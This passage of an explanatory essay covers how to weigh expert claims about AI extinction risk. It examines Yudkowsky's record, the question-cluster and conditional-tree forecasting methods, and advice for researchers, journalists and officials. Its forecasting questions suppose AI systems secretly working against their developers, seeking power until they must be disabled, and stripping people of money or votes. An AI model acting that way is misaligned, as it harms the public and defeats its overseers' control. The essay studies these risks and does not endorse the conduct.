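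7. What does the speaker expect to happen soon if the claim is right?

Yudkowsky's 2022 claim, as Garfinkel summarises it, is that misaligned AI has a "virtually 100% chance" of killing everyone on Earth. This summary gives no date and doesn't specify whether governments could still prevent the disaster by stopping AI development. A more precise version would be that if companies build AI far more capable than people using anything like present methods, everyone will almost certainly die. Yudkowsky might word it differently, so a reader who is able to check the wording with him should do so.

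The claim has at least four parts, and his record bears on them very unevenly:

| Part of the claim | What Yudkowsky's record shows |
|---|---|
| Someone will build AI far more capable than people | He took this seriously long before most people, but his early dates were much too soon |
| It will improve too quickly for people to correct their mistakes | He underrated the need for computing power; the speed is still uncertain |
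| Nobody will learn to control its goals in time | No scored predictions |
| It will then kill everyone | No scored predictions about AI; his prediction about nanotechnology was wrong |

Splitting the claim into parts also shows how much the result depends on the way the claim is set up. If disaster requires all four parts to be true, a 99% chance of disaster means that each part must have a probability of about 99.7%, given the ones before it. Hardly anything in politics or technology is that certain. But a pessimist can argue instead that survival requires four things to go right. If each has a 30% chance, the chance of survival is 0.3⁴, or under 1%. Both calculations are valid. The disagreement is about whether the result will be safety or disaster if nobody does anything clever, and a reader can't settle that from Yudkowsky's record.

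Nobody has scored Yudkowsky's record neutrally. Garfinkel went looking for failures, and he says Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes. Equally qualified people put the risk far lower than Yudkowsky does. Garfinkel's estimate was in single digits, and the median among experts in the 2022 tournament was 3%. Many of them still think the danger is serious, so they disagree more with Yudkowsky's certainty than with his view that AI is dangerous.

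Yudkowsky has spent his career on the danger from AI and would find it hard to learn that he had exaggerated it. But Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him, has often warned them against doing so, and has explained his reasoning at great length so that others can check it.

The last question is the hardest to answer from the claim itself. Someone who expects certain death and someone who expects a 10% risk might make much the same predictions for next year, so a reader needs an event to which they assign different probabilities. Suppose Yudkowsky gave a 90% chance that a leading AI company would find one of its models secretly working against it by some date, and his critics gave 30%. A reader who had put a 20% chance on Yudkowsky's general view would raise that to 43% if the event happened and lower it to about 3% if it didn't.

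On this evidence, Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to read what he has written about controlling an AI's goals, but a poor one for adopting a probability near 100%, because his record is weakest or missing on the parts of the claim that would have to be almost certain. A reader could still reach a very high probability by studying the arguments rather than relying on his reputation.

### Question clusters

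A speaker may not know which near-term events to name. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose finding them by combining scenario planning with forecasting. Scenario planners imagine several futures without saying which is likely. Forecasters give probabilities, but only for questions so precise that a clairvoyant could answer without asking for clarification, such as "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" rather than "Will I fall in love?"

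Scoblic and Tetlock propose writing a cluster of precise, short-range questions for each scenario. They take four futures for China in 2050 (triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding) from a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Their questions for the triumphant future include whether China would control a disputed island in the South China Sea by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television would have more African viewers than Voice of America. The questions in a cluster should cover different subjects, so that one misleading event doesn't determine the conclusion. Officials can use the forecasts before the events happen. If good forecasters raise their estimate of the chance that China will take the island from 10% to 20%, that change already matters to the US Navy.

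Choosing the questions is difficult. China's economy grew by about 5% in 2023, but that is hardly evidence against a triumphant China, because growth above 10% was unlikely in any scenario. If growth above 10% had a 10% chance in the triumphant scenario and a 1% chance in the others, the likelihood ratio for growth not exceeding 10% is 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.91.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, tried a simplified version in its Foretell project. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe three scenarios for 2025 that differed in whether tensions between the United States and China rose and whether the AI industry boomed. They broke each scenario into trends, found statistics for each trend, and asked a crowd of forecasters, mostly graduate students, to predict the statistics. Then they measured how far the crowd expected each one to depart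 from its past course:

departure = (gap between the crowd's forecast and the historical projection) / (width of the projection's 95% confidence interval).

The crowd expected trade between the two countries in 2021 to be $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 142/156 ≈ 0.9. Averaging this with figures for visas, public opinion and military flights gave 0.6 for rising tensions. Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely.

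They were right about the tensions, and the AI industry also boomed, which matches one of the two. But trade in goods between the countries exceeded $650 billion in 2021, almost exactly matching the historical projection. The crowd was wrong about trade, and trade was a poor measure of tension, since companies kept buying and selling while the governments quarrelled. Page and colleagues called the project a proof of concept. One broadly correct result isn't enough to show that the method is better than an informed guess.

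### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a method that works backwards from a single outcome, whereas question clusters start from several imagined futures. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for earlier events that would change this estimate a lot. The interviewee gave a new estimate for each event, forming a simple tree of probabilities. The researchers used the interviews to write 75 questions precise enough to resolve.

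They then measured each question's "value of information", which is how much the answer should change a forecaster's mind on average. There are several ways to calculate this, and the simplest is to weight each possible change by its probability. Take a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and thinks a certain warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing. If it appears, the estimate would rise to 5.5%, and if not, it would fall to 0.5%. The average change is

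0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 percentage points.

Even a sign that would raise the estimate to 50% is hardly worth asking about if it has only one chance in 10,000 of appearing, because the average change in the estimate is about 0.01 percentage points.

Eight superforecasters rated a selection of the new questions and ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. These are some of the results, as the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would be expected to remove:

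| Question | Source | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffective response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems deprive many people in a country of money, votes or freedom of movement by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Must developers disable an AI that has been seeking power by 2050? | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Does "superalignment", the effort to align AI smarter than people, succeed? | Platform | 0.28% |
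| Does AI reach "human-machine intelligence parity"? | Platform | 0.14% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Learning the answer to the popular parity question from Metaculus would have given these superforecasters almost no information about extinction.

The method has therefore produced better questions, but nobody knows yet whether it leads to better answers. Even the best question would leave about 94% of the uncertainty unresolved. The superforecasters spent no more than a minute on each judgement, and they were only predicting how they would change their own minds. They were also all fairly sceptical about AI risk, whereas experts who were worried put more value on questions about whether researchers had managed to align AI. The interviews and question-writing took a lot of work, though McCaslin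 and colleagues think language models could do some of it. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast four of the most informative questions, and the first useful check will come in 2030.

*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* raises the problem that people who disagree often see the world in different terms. One person may think of advanced AI as a product that companies sell, and another as a new kind of agent with its own goals. A question about AI revenue could matter a lot to the first person and very little to the second. If there are no questions that both think matter, a tree of forecasting questions can show where they disagree but can't show who is right.

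### What researchers can do

Researchers could help their listeners by separating their own conclusions from borrowed ones. An interpretability researcher might say that she concluded from her own experiments that a tool catches most lies in today's models, that she took her 10% estimate of catastrophe from a colleague, and that she doesn't know enough about Congress to predict whether a law would pass. Her audience could then trust her about the tool and avoid counting the colleague's estimate twice.

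Ngo worries that people who blend everyone else's opinions into their own start a cycle in which followers defer to people who are themselves deferring. It would help if researchers gave two figures. A researcher could say that the arguments alone lead her to 30%, but that she lowers this to 10% because other people disagree. Colleagues would learn more from the 30%, while an official would do better to use the 10%.

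Refusing to answer is sometimes the most helpful response, particularly when a question at the end of a technical talk is really about politics, but it can also be an excuse. At a conference covered by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Philip Tetlock pointed out that eminent people have little reason to give numbers, since "the best they can do is tie" and they could lose status by being wrong. Instead, they use vague phrases like "a distinct possibility". A researcher who gives an opinion in public should be willing to attach a probability and a date to it.

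### What journalists and officials can do

A journalist writing about whether outside testing would prevent AI accidents needs more than one kind of expert. A famous AI researcher can explain what the tests detect, but someone who has inspected factories or banks will know more about how companies get around inspectors. Perhaps neither will know whether the legislature will pay for enough staff.

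Journalists reporting a disagreement should explain where the experts differ, as well as quoting each side. For example, two experts may agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about whether companies will behave responsibly. Journalists can also check whether ten people who signed the same letter reached their views separately. The Reuters Institute (2026), in guidance for journalists, warns of "epistemic nihilism", the view that no source of knowledge can be trusted. An article that reports only that experts disagree may push readers towards this view, even though the experts agree on a good deal.

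Officials can start from the decision they have to make. At the same conference, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute argued that forecasters should begin with the questions policymakers care about rather than the academic literature. For example, an official deciding whether to require emergency shutdown plans at data centres needs to know only whether the risk is high enough to justify their cost. If the advisers disagree, the official could ask each what they expect to see within a year, and choose a measure that is easy to strengthen or withdraw once those predictions can be checked.

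Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who spoke on the same panel, judges disaster planning by how much harm it avoids, because some disasters will happen anyway. Her example was a disaster that kills 4,000 people instead of 100,000. An official who takes that approach can prepare for an AI accident without settling how likely one is, although the budget will still depend on someone's estimate of that likelihood.
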